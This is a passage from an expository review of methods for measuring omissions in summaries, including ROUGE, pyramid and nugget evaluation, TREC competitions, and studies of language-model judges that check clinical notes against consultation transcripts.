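Liu, Fabbri and colleagues measured the difference with Kendall's tau in *Revisiting the Gold Standard* (2022). Tau is the number of pairs that two rankings put in the same order, minus the number they put in opposite orders, divided by the total number of pairs. On articles from CNN and the *Daily Mail*, ROUGE-1 had a tau of 0.79 with human scores for content when it ranked 12 systems, but only 0.47 when it ranked individual summaries. It was also less reliable when systems were similar in quality. Liu and colleagues sorted the 66 possible pairs of systems into six groups by how far apart their human scores were.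 ROUGE-1 ordered every pair correctly in the four groups with the largest differences, but its tau was only 0.09 in the closest group, equivalent to ordering six of 11 pairs correctly.

Rephrasing became a more serious problem when language models began to write summaries. *QAPyramid* reports human and automatic scores on 50 news articles for five older models, trained on summaries from the same collection, and five general-purpose language models. By the human count, GPT-4's summaries expressed 55% of the reference content and those of PEGASUS, one of the older models, 46%. But PEGASUS had the higher ROUGE-2 score, 0.23 to 0.19. GPT-4's summaries were longer, but their human score was still slightly higher after an adjustment for length. ROUGE-2 had a tau of 0.60 with the human scores among the five older models and only 0.16 among all ten systems.

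### Splitting one reference into facts

Comparing facts instead of words avoids this problem, and using a single reference keeps the work manageable. The human scores that Liu and colleagues used came from this kind of method. They split each reference into atomic content units, which are facts that don't need further splitting, and gave each unit just enough context to make sense on its own. Crowd workers then marked whether each unit was present in the candidate, and the score is the share of units present.

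Workers who answered several small yes-or-no questions agreed well, with an alpha of 0.75. When workers from the same pool instead gave a single rating, from 1 to 5, of how similar each candidate's content was to the reference's, alpha was only 0.27.

The method also took little enough work to use on a large scale. Liu and colleagues collected scores for about 22,000 summaries, and writing the units and other in-house work took just over 150 hours. A large sample matters when two systems perform similarly. If they differed by one or two points out of 100 on ROUGE-1, a test on 100 articles had only about a 20% chance of finding a significant difference in their human scores. With 500 articles, the chance was about 50%.

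An atomic content unit usually combines an action with the people or things involved, and a candidate summary must get all of it right to receive credit. One unit in Liu and colleagues' data was that a British firm had developed a vaccine. A summary that mentions the vaccine's development but not the firm gets no credit. QAPyramid therefore divides the reference into question-answer pairs. For each verb, a crowd worker writes questions, such as who developed something and what they developed, each with a short answer from the reference. Other workers decide whether the candidate supports each answer.

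This produced an average of 17 questions per reference, compared with 11 atomic content units for the same articles. For 21% of verbs, the candidate supported some but not all of the answers, so the finer division often made a difference. Agreement on whether an answer was present was about the same as for atomic content units, with an alpha of 0.74.

Two other workers checked each question, and they agreed in 90.7% of cases. Both accepted 89.7% of the questions, and with so few rejections, they would have agreed about 89% of the time by chance. The high acceptance rate does show that workers rarely wrote questions that others rejected. Only one worker wrote the questions for each verb, so we can't tell whether two people would write the same ones.

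Like the modified pyramid score, both methods reward long summaries, so each also has an adjusted score that penalises length. If a candidate has *s* words, not counting repetition, and the reference has *r*, QAPyramid multiplies the score of any candidate longer than its reference by

*e*^((1 − *s*/*r*) / 6).

A candidate twice as long as the reference loses about 15% of its score.

These methods lose the weights that a pyramid gets from agreement between writers. If the only reference for the industrial incident mentions both the injured workers and the postponed inspection, a candidate that leaves out the injuries scores the same as one that leaves out the inspection. QAPyramid can even give the less important fact more influence. "The failure injured two workers" produces two questions, while "The manager postponed the inspection until March because of staff shortages" produces four (who,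 what, until when and why). *QAPyramid* acknowledges that many minor details could outweigh more important information in this way.

High agreement on matching doesn't show that the reference's writer chose the right facts. In Nenkova and Passonneau's data, scores from a single reference gave the wrong result in about a third of comparisons between two summaries, even with careful annotation.

### Crowdsourced and automatic pyramids

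Another way to save money is to keep several references but annotate them more cheaply. In *Crowdsourcing Lightweight Pyramids for Manual Summary Evaluation*, Shapira, Gabay and colleagues (2019) replaced trained annotators with crowd workers. Two workers each picked eight facts from every reference, and a program removed duplicates and overlong sentences. With four references per topic, this left about 51 statements, from which they drew 32 at random. Five workers then judged whether a candidate summary supported each statement, and the majority decided.

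Nobody merged or weighted the statements from different references, but random sampling was a rough substitute for weighting. A fact that workers had picked from all four references was on the list four times, so it would appear in the sample 2.5 times on average. It had less than a 2% chance of being missed, compared with 37% for a fact on the list once.

The pyramid for each topic cost $4.80, and checking one system's summary against it cost $5.40. These figures don't include the references, which people had already written for the Document Understanding Conference. The systems' average scores correlated with expert pyramid scores at 0.81 on ten topics from 2005 and 0.74 on 20 topics from 2006. Experts' overall ratings correlated with the pyramid scores equally well in 2005, but at only 0.60 in 2006. Using three workers per statement instead of five to save money lowered the correlation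 by 0.06 to 0.08.

On some topics, the 32 statements seem to have left out important information, so systems that included it got unfairly low scores. A sample is therefore a poor way to check one summary for omissions, because a fact missing from the summary may also be missing from the sample.

*PyrEval*, a 2018 paper by Gao, Warner and Passonneau, describes a program of the same name that fully automates the annotation. The program splits the references into clauses and represents the meaning of each clause as a list of numbers. It groups clauses from different references if their numbers are similar enough, then gives each group a weight equal to the number of references in it, as in a manual pyramid. It matches the candidate's clauses to the groups in much the same way. Processing a topic with 26 summaries took about five minutes.

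On news collections from 2006 to 2010, PyrEval's average correlation with manual pyramid scores was between 0.41 and 0.55, depending on the year. Correlations for single topics varied widely, from −0.14 to 0.89. One cause was that the program treated compound nouns as separate words. In a topic about car safety, it put clauses about booster seats, back seats and crash tests into one meaningless group. It also often misread sentences in which "and" joined several parts.

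Language models write much better units. *On the Role of Summary Content Units in Text Summarization Evaluation* (Nawrath, Nowak and colleagues, 2024) compared several ways of producing them, always using the same program to match units to candidates. Two of these were crude, using either the reference's whole sentences or random phrases of three to five words as units. The table gives correlations with human pyramid scores. The first column of figures is for ranking systems in three news collections, and the others are for single summaries in each collection.

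| Units | Systems | Single summaries, one reference of about 20 words | Single summaries, one reference of about 64 words | Single summaries, four references of about 97 words each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written by people | 0.95–0.99 | 0.70 | 0.59 | 0.76 |
| Written by GPT-4 | 0.92–0.98 | 0.58 | 0.54 | 0.71 |
| Whole sentences | 0.93–0.97 | 0.37 | 0.48 | 0.73 |
| Random phrases | 0.90–0.96 | 0.38 | 0.36 | 0.65 |

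Even random phrases ranked the systems almost as well as human-written units did, so a high correlation at the system level is weak evidence that a method detects what a summary contains. The human-written units had a clear advantage only for individual summaries with one short reference. Part of that advantage may come from the matching program, which was trained on human-written units.

Nawrath and colleagues also tried turning each sentence into a graph of who did what to whom, then splitting the graph into facts. For single summaries, this did no better than an earlier method that used semantic roles, which are labels for the part each phrase plays in an event. They thought their rules for splitting the graphs were too simple. People who rated the units for clarity and accuracy found GPT-4's as good as the human ones, but GPT-4's were less useful for scoring short summaries. Nawrath and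 colleagues suspected that the human units had some quality the ratings didn't measure.

### Language models in the TREC evaluations

The largest recent tests come from TREC, the Text Retrieval Conference, which NIST also runs. In one of its competitions, held since 2024, systems answer questions in up to 400 words using passages from a large collection of web pages. The answers are in effect short summaries of many sources. Assessors score them against a list of content units called nuggets. A good answer must contain the "vital" nuggets, while "okay" nuggets are useful but optional.

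Nobody writes a reference summary in this method, because the nuggets come straight from the source passages. But someone still has to choose them. Pradeep, Campos and colleagues (2025), in *The Great Nugget Recall*, tested whether GPT-4o could do both this and the matching:

1. The model reads the relevant passages in turn and keeps updating a list of up to 30 nuggets.
2. It labels each nugget as vital or okay, and a program keeps the 20 most important.
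3. It marks each nugget as fully supported, partly supported or not supported by the answer.
4. The score is the share of vital nuggets that the answer fully supports.

For comparison, NIST's assessors scored the answers that 45 systems gave to 56 questions. For 36 questions, they edited the model's draft list of nuggets, which took about an hour per question. For the other 20, they wrote the list from scratch, which took about two and a half hours per question. They matched the nuggets to the answers themselves for all the questions.

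The fully automatic scores ranked the systems much as the assessors did. Tau was 0.89 where assessors had edited the model's list and 0.73 where they had written their own. The first figure may be higher partly because those assessors started from the model's draft. It is also based on more questions, and it fell to 0.83 when Pradeep and colleagues used only 20 of them.

Agreement on the answers to a single question was much lower, with an average tau between 0.36 and 0.54. Pradeep and colleagues call their framework "inadequate for fine-grained debugging of individual answers". Agreement improved when people chose the nuggets and the model only matched them. On the questions with edited lists, the average tau rose from 0.49 to 0.66. *QAPyramid* reports a similar pattern for single summaries. When GPT-4o did the matching with questions that people had written, tau with the fully manual scores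 was 0.63. It fell to 0.55 when another model wrote the questions, not far above the 0.50 for ROUGE-1.

The model also matched more strictly than the assessors. Given the same edited nuggets and answers, it marked 27% of nuggets as fully supported, while the assessors marked 36%. It marked nuggets as "partly supported" almost three times as often as they did. Anyone using its output to list omissions would have had to decide whether to count these partial matches.

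In a separate TREC competition in 2025, systems wrote reports from news articles in Arabic, Chinese, English and Russian. Lawrie, MacAvaney and colleagues (2026), in *Overview of the TREC 2025 RAGTIME Track*, had assessors write the nuggets without help from language models, so that model output couldn't influence which facts were listed as important. Llama 3 70B, an open model from 2024, then scored the reports, and assessors also scored the shorter ones. The two rankings of systems by nugget coverage had a tau of 0.55.

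The model also gave much higher coverage scores than the assessors did. For reports from the organisers' own system, it scored 50% of the nuggets as covered, while the assessors' figure was 23%. Differences in matching nuggets to the reports explain only part of this gap, because a nugget counted as covered only if the report also cited a source that supported it, and the assessors were stricter about citations. GPT-4o, by contrast, had been too strict by the assessors' standards, so a model's coverage score is hard to interpret until someone has compared it with human scores for the same task.

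These figures may understate what current models can do, since both GPT-4o and Llama 3 date from 2024. *Overview of the TREC 2025 Retrieval Augmented Generation (RAG) Track* (Upadhyay, Thakur and colleagues, 2026) describes the 2025 edition of the question-answering competition, in which four models, including the newer Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4.1, each proposed nuggets. GPT-4.1 then merged these into one list. One version of the scoring was fully automatic, but in the others NIST's assessors first edited the list by rewriting nuggets, splitting complicated ones and changing their importance ratings.

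Choosing what belongs on the list seems harder to automate than matching. In a trial run for the news reports, assessors highlighted useful passages and language models turned them into nuggets. This produced an average of 146 questions per report, compared with 16 when assessors chose the questions themselves in the main competition. Some of the topics differed, but such a large gap suggests that the models did little of the selecting. Lawrie and colleagues announced a new task for 2026 in which systems propose the questions a report should answer, and assessors compare them with their own. *DoGMaTiQ* (2026), which presents a way to generate such questions automatically, describes earlier results that relied on human-written nuggets as only partially automated.

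### How good are the references?

All the methods that use a reference treat it as the correct answer, or as part of one. Fox and colleagues checked whether this was justified for two public collections of medical consultations, PriMock57 and ACI-Bench. Both pair a transcript of each consultation with a clinician's note, and researchers often score AI-written notes by comparing them with the clinicians' notes. Fox and colleagues audited 53 clinicians' notes from PriMock57 and 45 from ACI-Bench against their transcripts. Every note had at least one discrepancy that mattered, with an average of 10.7 per note in PriMock57 and 7.1 in ACI-Bench.

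The audit found 1,030 discrepancies in the PriMock57 notes, including minor ones, and 574 of them (56%) were missing facts. Others were errors, and some stated a doctor's guess as fact. In one consultation the doctor said "i think you've got a little contusion", and the note recorded it as a definite diagnosis. The audit graded 345 of the discrepancies as critical, or more than six per note.

These figures need some caution because language models did the auditing, probably to a stricter standard than a clinician would apply. When Fox and colleagues had models list the core facts of consultations, the lists averaged 25 to 33 facts, depending on the collection, while lists written by people averaged 24. The audit also checked whether facts from the transcript appeared in the note, and Fox and colleagues accept that a concise note can properly leave some of them out. Many of the missing facts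 might therefore pass the swap test. After Fox and colleagues repaired all 98 notes, 17 still failed the strictest check, which could mean that those notes were still incomplete or that the check was too strict.

The count could also be too low, since models may have missed some discrepancies. Errors and false certainty are faults even in a note that is meant to be short. Even if most of the missing facts were reasonable to omit, we couldn't safely assume that a clinician's note contains everything important.

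Comparing a candidate summary with a flawed reference won't reveal a fact that both omit. A pyramid has the same problem when every writer forgets the same fact. If the measure penalises length, a candidate that includes the fact can even score lower than one that leaves it out.

Readers of news summaries have also rated machine summaries above the references. Liu and colleagues asked crowd workers to read 100 articles and rate from 1 to 5 how well each summary covered the important information. GPT-3, a now very old OpenAI model, averaged 3.76, while the references averaged 2.94, the lowest score. When the workers instead rated how closely the machine summaries matched the references, GPT-3 came last, so a team that relied on the references would have rejected the system that readers rated highest for coverage.

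The readers may have liked GPT-3's summaries for something other than their content. Workers who rated the summaries without seeing the articles couldn't have known what was left out, yet they gave almost the same scores as readers who had seen them: 3.72 for GPT-3 and 2.85 for the references. Ratings also rose with length, and GPT-3's summaries averaged about 70 words, compared with 55 for the references. The workers agreed poorly with one another about coverage, with an alpha of 0.22. On this evidence, readers' general preferences are no better than the references as a test for omissions.

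Better references would help researchers and buyers. A hospital could ask several doctors to write careful notes for a sample of consultations, then use them to compare AI products before choosing one. But when the product writes a note for a new patient, there is no reference, because the hospital bought the product so that doctors wouldn't have to write one. Whoever checks that note has only the record of the consultation to compare it with.

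## How well do language models find omissions without a reference?

A language model can read the record of a consultation and the note, then report whether anything important is missing. To test how well this works, Fox and colleagues took the repaired clinicians' notes, which contained the core facts from the transcripts, and paired them with copies that each had one error. Of the 500 pairs, 298 have a copy that lacks a fact, and 202 have a copy with an added or altered fact. None of the consultations involved real patients.

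Removing a fact completely was difficult because clinical notes repeat information. A panel of models passed only 71 of 126 attempts to remove every trace of a fact. In most of the failures, some form of the fact remained or the note no longer read naturally. The benchmark also includes pairs in which a fragment of the fact survives, and pairs in which the note states the whole fact again elsewhere. The main results cover 495 pairs, 293 of them omissions, along with the 112 repaired notes.

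### Eight versions of one judge

The judge in the main tests was OpenAI's GPT-5.4, without step-by-step reasoning. Fox and colleagues chose this setting to match the time and money that evaluations usually have in practice. They varied three things:

- whether the judge checked only that the transcript supported the note, or also that nothing important was missing
- whether it answered yes or no, or gave a score from 0 to 10
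- whether they asked it once, or eight times and combined the answers.

This produced eight designs. For each one, the table shows paired discrimination (0.5 is chance) and the share of notes flagged when only one version was provided.

| Judge checks for | Answer | Times asked | Discrimination, added or altered content | Discrimination, omissions | Incomplete notes flagged | Repaired notes flagged |
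|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Support only | Yes/no | 1 | 0.875 | 0.500 | 9.6% | 8.9% |
| Support only | Yes/no | 8 | 0.904 | 0.509 | 9.6% | 7.4% |
| Support only | Score | 1 | 0.911 | 0.549 | 1.0% | 1.5% |
| Support only | Score | 8 | 0.944 | 0.582 | 2.4% | 2.1% |
| Support and gaps | Yes/no | 1 | 0.792 | 0.539 | 40.3% | 31.8% |
| Support and gaps | Yes/no | 8 | 0.869 | 0.591 | 42.3% | 32.1% |
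| Support and gaps | Score | 1 | 0.895 | 0.585 | 4.7% | 5.7% |
| Support and gaps | Score | 8 | 0.939 | 0.634 | 8.3% | 6.5% |

Every design detected added or altered content well but omissions poorly. The low figures for omissions come mostly from ties. When GPT-5.4 gave a single score for support and gaps, the incomplete note got the lower score in 27% of pairs and the same score in 63%. Counting each tie as half gives 0.27 + 0.63 / 2, or about 0.585.

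None of the eight designs would be useful for checking a single note. The two that flagged about 40% of incomplete notes also flagged nearly a third of the repaired ones, far above the 10% limit that Fox and colleagues set for clinical use. The others flagged complete and incomplete notes at almost the same rate.

The best design detected omissions better when the missing fact was critical (discrimination of 0.683) than when it was peripheral (0.568). It also detected complete removals better (0.690) than removals that left a fragment (0.607).

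Fox and colleagues repeated two of the designs with Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. Discrimination was 0.551 and 0.683 on omissions, against 0.951 and 0.961 on other errors, so the gap wasn't unique to GPT-5.4. But the better of the two designs flagged 19.9% of incomplete notes and only 2.1% of repaired ones, and no GPT-5.4 design came close to that. Some of this advantage may come from reasoning, which users can't switch off completely in Gemini. Both companies have since released stronger models, so the study's figures may understate what current models can do.

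### Finding gaps when importance doesn't matter

Model judges might miss omissions because they misjudge what is important, or because they have trouble noticing that something is absent. *AbsenceBench* (Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2025) tested only the second possibility. The researchers removed about a tenth of the lines from poems, number sequences and sets of changes to computer code, then gave 14 models both the original and the shortened version and asked for the missing lines. Every missing line counted equally, so the models didn't have to judge importance, and a basic file-comparison program could do the task.

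The scores are F1 percentages, which combine the share of missing lines that a model found with the share of its answers that were correct, and are high only if both are high. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Flash with reasoning, scored 95.4% on number sequences and 87.3% on poems, but only 30.9% on code. It averaged 71.2%, compared with 42.0% for GPT-4o. Three of the models also looked for lines that Fu and colleagues had inserted into poems and code. They scored about 99.5% on poems and at least 86.2% on code, and their average score was about 57 points lower for omissions than for insertions.

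Fu and colleagues suspected that the cause was attention, the mechanism language models use to look up relevant parts of a text. Attention finds a piece of text by matching its key, and a missing line has no key to match. When the researchers put a marker wherever a line was missing, scores rose by 35.7% on average. This fits their explanation, but the marker also makes the task easier by showing where to look. A checker couldn't place these markers without already knowing where the omissions were.

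These models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do much better. Even so, the results weaken one argument for the claim that checking a summary is nearly as hard as writing it. That claim rests on the difficulty of deciding what matters, and *AbsenceBench* doesn't require models to decide that. Some of the judges' failures on clinical notes may therefore come from a weakness of language models that a person or a simple program doesn't have.

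### Rewording the question

Across the eight designs, telling the judge to look for gaps raised its discrimination on omissions by 0.052 on average, asking for a score instead of yes or no raised it by 0.053, and asking eight times raised it by 0.036. All three changes together raised it from 0.500 to 0.634. None of them made the judge usable on single notes, because they mostly changed how often it flagged notes, whether or not the notes had omissions.

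Fox and colleagues also tested a longer prompt that their company already used to check notes, which included the instruction "Omissions are NOT errors". When they deleted this and a related phrase, the share of incomplete notes that the judge flagged fell from 16.4% to 13.1%. Adding an instruction to report clinically significant omissions raised it to 25.6%. The judge flagged 12.1% of repaired notes with each of the three versions, so the explicit instruction improved detection without adding false alarms, though these were still too common.

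Fox and colleagues then used a program called GEPA to search for a better prompt. GEPA has a language model read examples of a judge's mistakes and rewrite the prompt, and it keeps the versions that do better. In the main search, GEPA chose between prompts using notes from 20 consultations, and the researchers tested the winners on 47 others that the search had not used. The best new prompt for the single-score judge gained 7.3 points of discrimination on the 20 consultations, but only 0.4 on the 47. Another prompt, for a judge that checks one fact at a time, gained 5.2 points on the 20 and lost 2.3 on the 47. Neither gain on the 20 was statistically significant, so the search had probably picked prompts that did well by chance on a small sample.

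An earlier search had produced a prompt that instructed the judge to list the facts in the transcript, then check the note for each one. This prompt also failed at first, but Fox and colleagues had run the judge without reasoning and limited the length of its answers, so it could not work through these steps.

### Listing the facts first

Fox and colleagues had independently built a system that works in much the same way. In its simplest form, it has two steps:

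1. A model reads the transcript, but not the note, and lists the clinically important facts, of which there are about 39 per consultation.
2. The judge reads the note and marks each fact as present or absent.

The score is the share of facts present. Discrimination averaged 0.786 over three runs on 131 omission pairs from the 47 held-out consultations. The best of the eight earlier designs scored between 0.531 and 0.649 on the same pairs.

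The list of facts accounts for about 30% of the gain, and the separate verdicts account for the rest. A judge that gave one overall score had a discrimination of 0.570 on these pairs. Adding a list of facts to its prompt raised this to 0.634, and separate verdicts on each fact raised it to 0.786. The split is approximate because the 0.634 comes from one run and the judge's discrimination without the list ranged from 0.508 to 0.603.

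Chen and colleagues found a similar advantage for narrow questions when they tested models on simple spelling rules. The largest model in their main series, Qwen2.5-72B, had an F1 of 0.77 when it judged words one at a time, but 0.48 when it had to write out all the words that fit the rule. In both cases it could see the full list of candidates.

The system improved when it went through the source as a writer does, without looking at the summary. This supports the view that most of the work in checking for omissions is surveying the source. It also suggests that matching facts to a summary is easier, at least when a model has to answer about each fact separately.

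### Using the verdicts

Someone still has to decide which missing facts make a note unacceptable. If the simple system flagged every note that lacked any listed fact, it would flag 72.3% of the repaired notes.

Averaging the verdicts doesn't solve this problem. One missing fact out of 38 lowers the average by less than three percentage points, whether it is an allergy or a minor detail. Wanner, Azzopardi and colleagues (2025), in *All claims are equal, but some claims are more equal than others*, describe the same weakness in tests of whether a model's answers are accurate and complete. They made VITALERRORS, a set of 6,733 questions with answers altered slightly to omit or falsify key information. Existing measures were insensitive to these errors because they gave every claim the same weight. In their example, when the question is how many planets there are, an answer that omits the number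 eight gets the same score as one that omits that Venus is a planet. Measures that take importance into account detected such errors more reliably.

To account for importance, Fox and colleagues added a step before the note is checked. Another model removes unsupported and duplicate facts from the list and grades the rest as critical, supporting or peripheral. The system then flags a note if any critical fact is missing. On the full set of 495 pairs, this rule caught 24.6% of incomplete notes and 39.7% of those that lacked a critical fact. It flagged 2.7% of repaired notes. On the held-out notes, it caught 2.7 times as many omissions as averaging the same verdicts did, with the same number of false alarms.

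The rule's results depend heavily on the grades. When Fox and colleagues extended the rule to supporting facts, it caught 59.0% of incomplete notes but also flagged 35.7% of repaired ones. The model may also have graded too many facts as critical. Fox, a physician, regraded ten of the missing facts that had triggered the rule, without seeing the model's grades, and rated only one as critical. After seeing the model's reasons, he accepted six, though he considered all ten important enough to belong in the note.

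The other usable detector was the prompt from the early search, which does the listing and checking in one request. With reasoning on, it gave nearly all repaired notes a perfect 10, so Fox and colleagues flagged any note that scored lower. By majority vote over three runs, it caught 36.9% of incomplete notes and 58.9% of those missing a critical fact, and it flagged 6.2% of repaired notes.

| | Graded list of facts | Single prompt with reasoning |
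|---|---|---|
| Incomplete notes caught | 24.6% | 36.9% |
| Notes missing a critical fact caught | 39.7% | 58.9% |
| False alarms | 2.7% | 6.2% |
| Cost of one run per note | $0.45 | $0.046 |
| What a flag tells the reader | The missing fact and its grade | A score below 10 |

The single prompt finds more omissions and costs a tenth as much as the graded list. But its warning doesn't identify the missing fact, as the graded list does, so a doctor has to reread the whole transcript to find the problem.

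Passing either detector is only weak evidence that a note is complete. Suppose a hospital checks 1,000 notes, 200 of which have an omission. At the rates in the table, the single prompt would catch about 74 of the 200 and wrongly flag about 50 of the other 800. It would pass the remaining 876 notes, of which 126 would have an omission. A note that passes would therefore have a 14% chance of containing an omission, compared with 20% before the check. With the graded list, the chance would be 16%.

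Listing and grading the facts accounts for about 90% of the graded list's $0.45 cost, and comparing them with the note accounts for only 10%. Fox and colleagues used more expensive models for listing and grading, so these shares don't measure effort exactly. But most of the money goes to steps that come before the note is read, and those steps are much like the writer's job.

### Does more reasoning help?

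More reasoning helps, but not enough to make up for asking one broad question. The table shows discrimination on omissions in the held-out pairs. Each prompt is worded the same in both columns.

| Prompt | No reasoning | High reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| One score for support and gaps | 0.570 | 0.670 |
| The same, with a list of facts | 0.634 | 0.699 |
| A detailed prompt about omissions, written by hand | 0.635 | 0.649 |
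| The prompt from the early search | 0.546 | 0.669 |
| Separate verdict on each fact | 0.786 | – |

Even with both the list and high reasoning, a judge that gave one overall score did worse than one that gave separate verdicts without reasoning. It also cost about three times as much per note, not counting the cost of the list.

Reasoning also improved the detection of added and altered content, so the gap between detecting these errors and detecting omissions grew. This finding rests on only 20 pairs, so the size of the increase is uncertain.

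With reasoning, the plain request for a score discriminated as well as the prompt from the early search. That prompt was usable because it gave complete notes a perfect score so consistently. Fox and colleagues didn't test whether the plain request would do this as well, so the instruction to list facts may matter less in a reasoning model than the comparison of detectors suggests.

### Facts that appear twice

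All the usable methods failed when a note lost the main statement of a fact but still mentioned the fact elsewhere. For example, a note might be missing an examination finding under "Examination" but still refer to it in the doctor's conclusions. The graded list caught none of the 57 notes of this kind, and the single prompt caught four.

It is debatable whether these are omissions. If a summary still states a fact, a reader can find it, and under the swap test nothing is missing. Without these 57 pairs, the graded list's detection rate rises from 24.6% to 30.5% and the single prompt's from 36.9% to 44.1%. Fox and colleagues argue that the notes are still faulty, because in 55 of the 61 examples they built, the surviving statement was under a different heading. A doctor who looks only at the examination section would miss it. They suggest checking each section separately, which would treat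 the problem as misplaced information.

### Is the test circular?

Fox and colleagues built the benchmark by listing the facts in each transcript and removing one from the note. The best detectors also list the facts and look for each one, so they may do well simply because they repeat this procedure. The same model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, wrote the lists for both the benchmark and the detectors.

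Fox and colleagues offer three replies. They tested another fact-listing method, with different prompts and with GPT-5.4 writing the lists, and its discrimination on the held-out pairs was 0.801, about the same as their own system's. Their own method recovered 646 of the 650 facts that people had already written down for 27 of the consultations. Fox also reviewed ten notes on which the graded list and the best single-score judge disagreed, without knowing which verdict came from which method, and agreed with the graded list on all ten.

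These replies make it unlikely that the result depends on particular prompts or on one model, but they don't settle whether the missing facts belonged in the notes. Fox judged whether each note contained a certain fact, not whether a good note would include it. The benchmark counts a note as incomplete if it lacks a fact from a list, so a method that works from such lists will naturally match that standard. Fox and colleagues call the lack of independent clinical judgements on this point the main unresolved question about the study's validity.

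Fox and colleagues' test on notes written by three commercial AI products provides some outside evidence. They ran their detectors on 87 notes in which a panel of models had confirmed omissions in a separate study, and on 174 of the many notes in which the panel had found nothing wrong.

| Detector | Notes with confirmed omissions flagged | Other notes flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Best single-score judge | 29.9% | 9.8% |
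| Graded list of facts | 51.7% | 22.4% |
| Single prompt with reasoning | 85.1% | 44.2% |
| Single prompt, with a new threshold | 32.2% | 5.2% |

On real notes, the thresholds that had worked on the benchmark produced far too many false alarms, although some of these may be real omissions that the panel missed. After Fox and colleagues set a new threshold for the single prompt, it caught only slightly more omissions than the single-score judge, with about half the false alarms, so its advantage was much smaller than on the benchmark. However, the graded list often identified the right fact. It flagged 45 notes with confirmed omissions, and in 34 of them its warning matched the fact that the panel had identified, according to an automatic comparison of the wording.

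Fox and his co-authors work for Composo, a company that sells tools for evaluating AI, and they designed the graded-list system that their paper recommends. They have published the prompts, the benchmark and the judges' answers on it, so others can check those results. They also report that their company's judge did badly on omissions.

### Is a simpler method better?

Dejl, Barry and colleagues (2026), in *Comprehensiveness Metrics for Automatic Evaluation of Factual Recall in Text Generation*, seem at first to contradict the case for checking facts one by one. They compared three ways of finding what an answer to a question leaves out of a set of source texts:

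- The inference method splits the sources and the answer into single statements and discards irrelevant ones. A model then decides which statements imply which others, and any source statement that the answer doesn't imply counts as missing.
- The question method turns the texts into questions, answers each one from the sources and from the answer under test, and compares the results.
- The end-to-end method gives a model the question, the sources and the answer together, and asks it to list the facts that the answer covers and those it misses.

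The end-to-end method was surprisingly effective compared with the other two, although its results were less robust, less detailed and harder to interpret.

The inference method has an obvious practical weakness. If the answer has *r* statements and the sources have *c*, it needs

2*rc* + *c*(*c* − 1)

comparisons. With 10 statements in the answer and 40 in the sources, that is 2,360. The model also sees each pair of statements out of context, and Dejl and colleagues point out that this can lead to mistakes.

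The findings conflict less than they appear to, because the end-to-end method requires the model to list the missing facts, unlike the single-score judges that failed on clinical notes. It is closer to the single prompt that told a reasoning model to list facts and check them, which also caught more omissions than a multi-stage system. Both studies suggest that a model can list and check facts in one request, though with some loss of detail.

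Dejl and colleagues' task was also easier in one respect, because the question told the model which facts were relevant, whereas someone checking a clinical note has to work that out from the whole consultation. They used sources that contradict each other and answers that reflect only some of them, so a missing fact was often one side of a known dispute. Success on this task is weak evidence that a model can decide what matters when nobody has asked a specific question.

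### Do models and clinicians find the same omissions?

In *Same Verdict, Different Reasons*, DeLucia, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested three language models as judges on a task with no source. Llama 3.3 70B, GPT-5 Mini and a medical model called OpenBioLLM-70B read a patient's question and a chatbot's answer, then decided whether the answer left out something important for the patient's safety. They judged one set of 540 answers that clinicians had marked for omissions and another of 1,281 that GPT-4.1 had graded against clinicians' criteria.

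AUROC ranged from 0.49 to 0.66, where 0.5 is chance, excluding one circular comparison. To find 90% of the incomplete answers with these judges, clinicians would have to read at least 90% of all the answers, which is no better than choosing answers at random. Adding examples to the prompt mostly made the judges flag more answers, but didn't consistently help them tell complete answers from incomplete ones. Fox and colleagues saw the same thing when they reworded their prompts.

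Checklists worked only when clinicians had written them. On the larger set, judges using the clinicians' criteria reached an AUROC of 0.85 to 0.93. DeLucia and colleagues excluded this result because the same criteria had determined the correct answers, but it suggests that models can check an answer against a list. On the smaller set, where models wrote the checklists themselves, AUROC was only 0.50 to 0.51. The sets differ in other ways, so the comparison isn't exact, but the gap is what we would expect if choosing the items were the hard part.

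Even when a judge and a clinician both rated an answer incomplete, they often identified different omissions. They raised the same main concern in 24.6% of cases, partly overlapping concerns in 45.2% and entirely different concerns in 30.2%. In one example, a pregnant woman had asked about lifting weights. The clinician objected that the answer didn't warn her to avoid weights that could fall on her abdomen, while the judge flagged the lack of a list of warning signs and of conditions that make weightlifting unsafe. Adding only what the judge flagged would have left the clinician's concern unaddressed. GPT-5 Mini sorted the cases into these categories, so the exact percentages are uncertain.

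When the judges wrongly called an answer incomplete, it was most often because they asked for details the clinician considered unnecessary. When they wrongly called an answer complete, they had usually shown no awareness of the clinician's concern. Both mistakes involve deciding what the reader needs, which supports the claim that checking and writing require similar judgement. However, answering a medical question without a source is harder than checking a summary, because someone checking a summary can find every candidate fact in the source.

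### How well do physicians do?

People may not share the models' particular difficulty finding omissions. Fox and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Biro, Handley and colleagues, *Opportunities and risks of artificial intelligence in patient portal messaging in primary care*, in which physicians reviewed AI-drafted patient messages containing deliberate errors. The physicians caught omissions about as often as factual errors, but only a quarter to a third of each.

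This counts against the idea that omissions are always much harder to find than other errors. But according to Fox and colleagues, the physicians didn't have the source document. The argument that additions are easier to check depends on the checker being able to look up each statement in the source. Without the source, a false statement can be as hard to recognise as a missing one, so we can't tell from the equal rates how the physicians would have done with both texts.

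Having the source also seems to help with omissions. When Bedi and colleagues gave clinicians the source alongside the summary, the clinicians still found only 50.4% of the omissions, a figure Fox and colleagues regard as optimistic. That is better than either of the usable detectors did on the clinical benchmark, although the texts and tests were different.

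## Can importance be decided in advance, so that the checker only compares?

Most of the cost of Fox and colleagues' detector came from listing and grading the facts, which the models had to repeat for every consultation. If someone could decide beforehand which facts matter, the checker would only have to compare the summary against them. Pyramids work this way, but they need several writers for each source. Researchers have tried cheaper methods that either avoid deciding what is important or leave that decision to someone else.

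### Learning importance from past summaries

Clinicians have summarised hospital stays for decades, and their summaries show what they thought worth including. Lin and colleagues used such summaries to build OmitEHR, an omission detector that predicts salience and coverage separately for each sentence in a patient's record. Salience is the probability that a clinician would include the sentence's content. Coverage is 2 if the summary states the content directly, 1 if it reflects it indirectly and 0 if the content is absent. The detector takes the most salient sentences and reports those with a coverage of 0.

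Only coverage depends on the summary, so a model can learn to predict salience in advance. Lin and colleagues did this in four steps:

1. GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, compared every sentence from 5,000 hospital admissions with the summary that a clinician had written of the same admission, and labelled it 0, 1 or 2.
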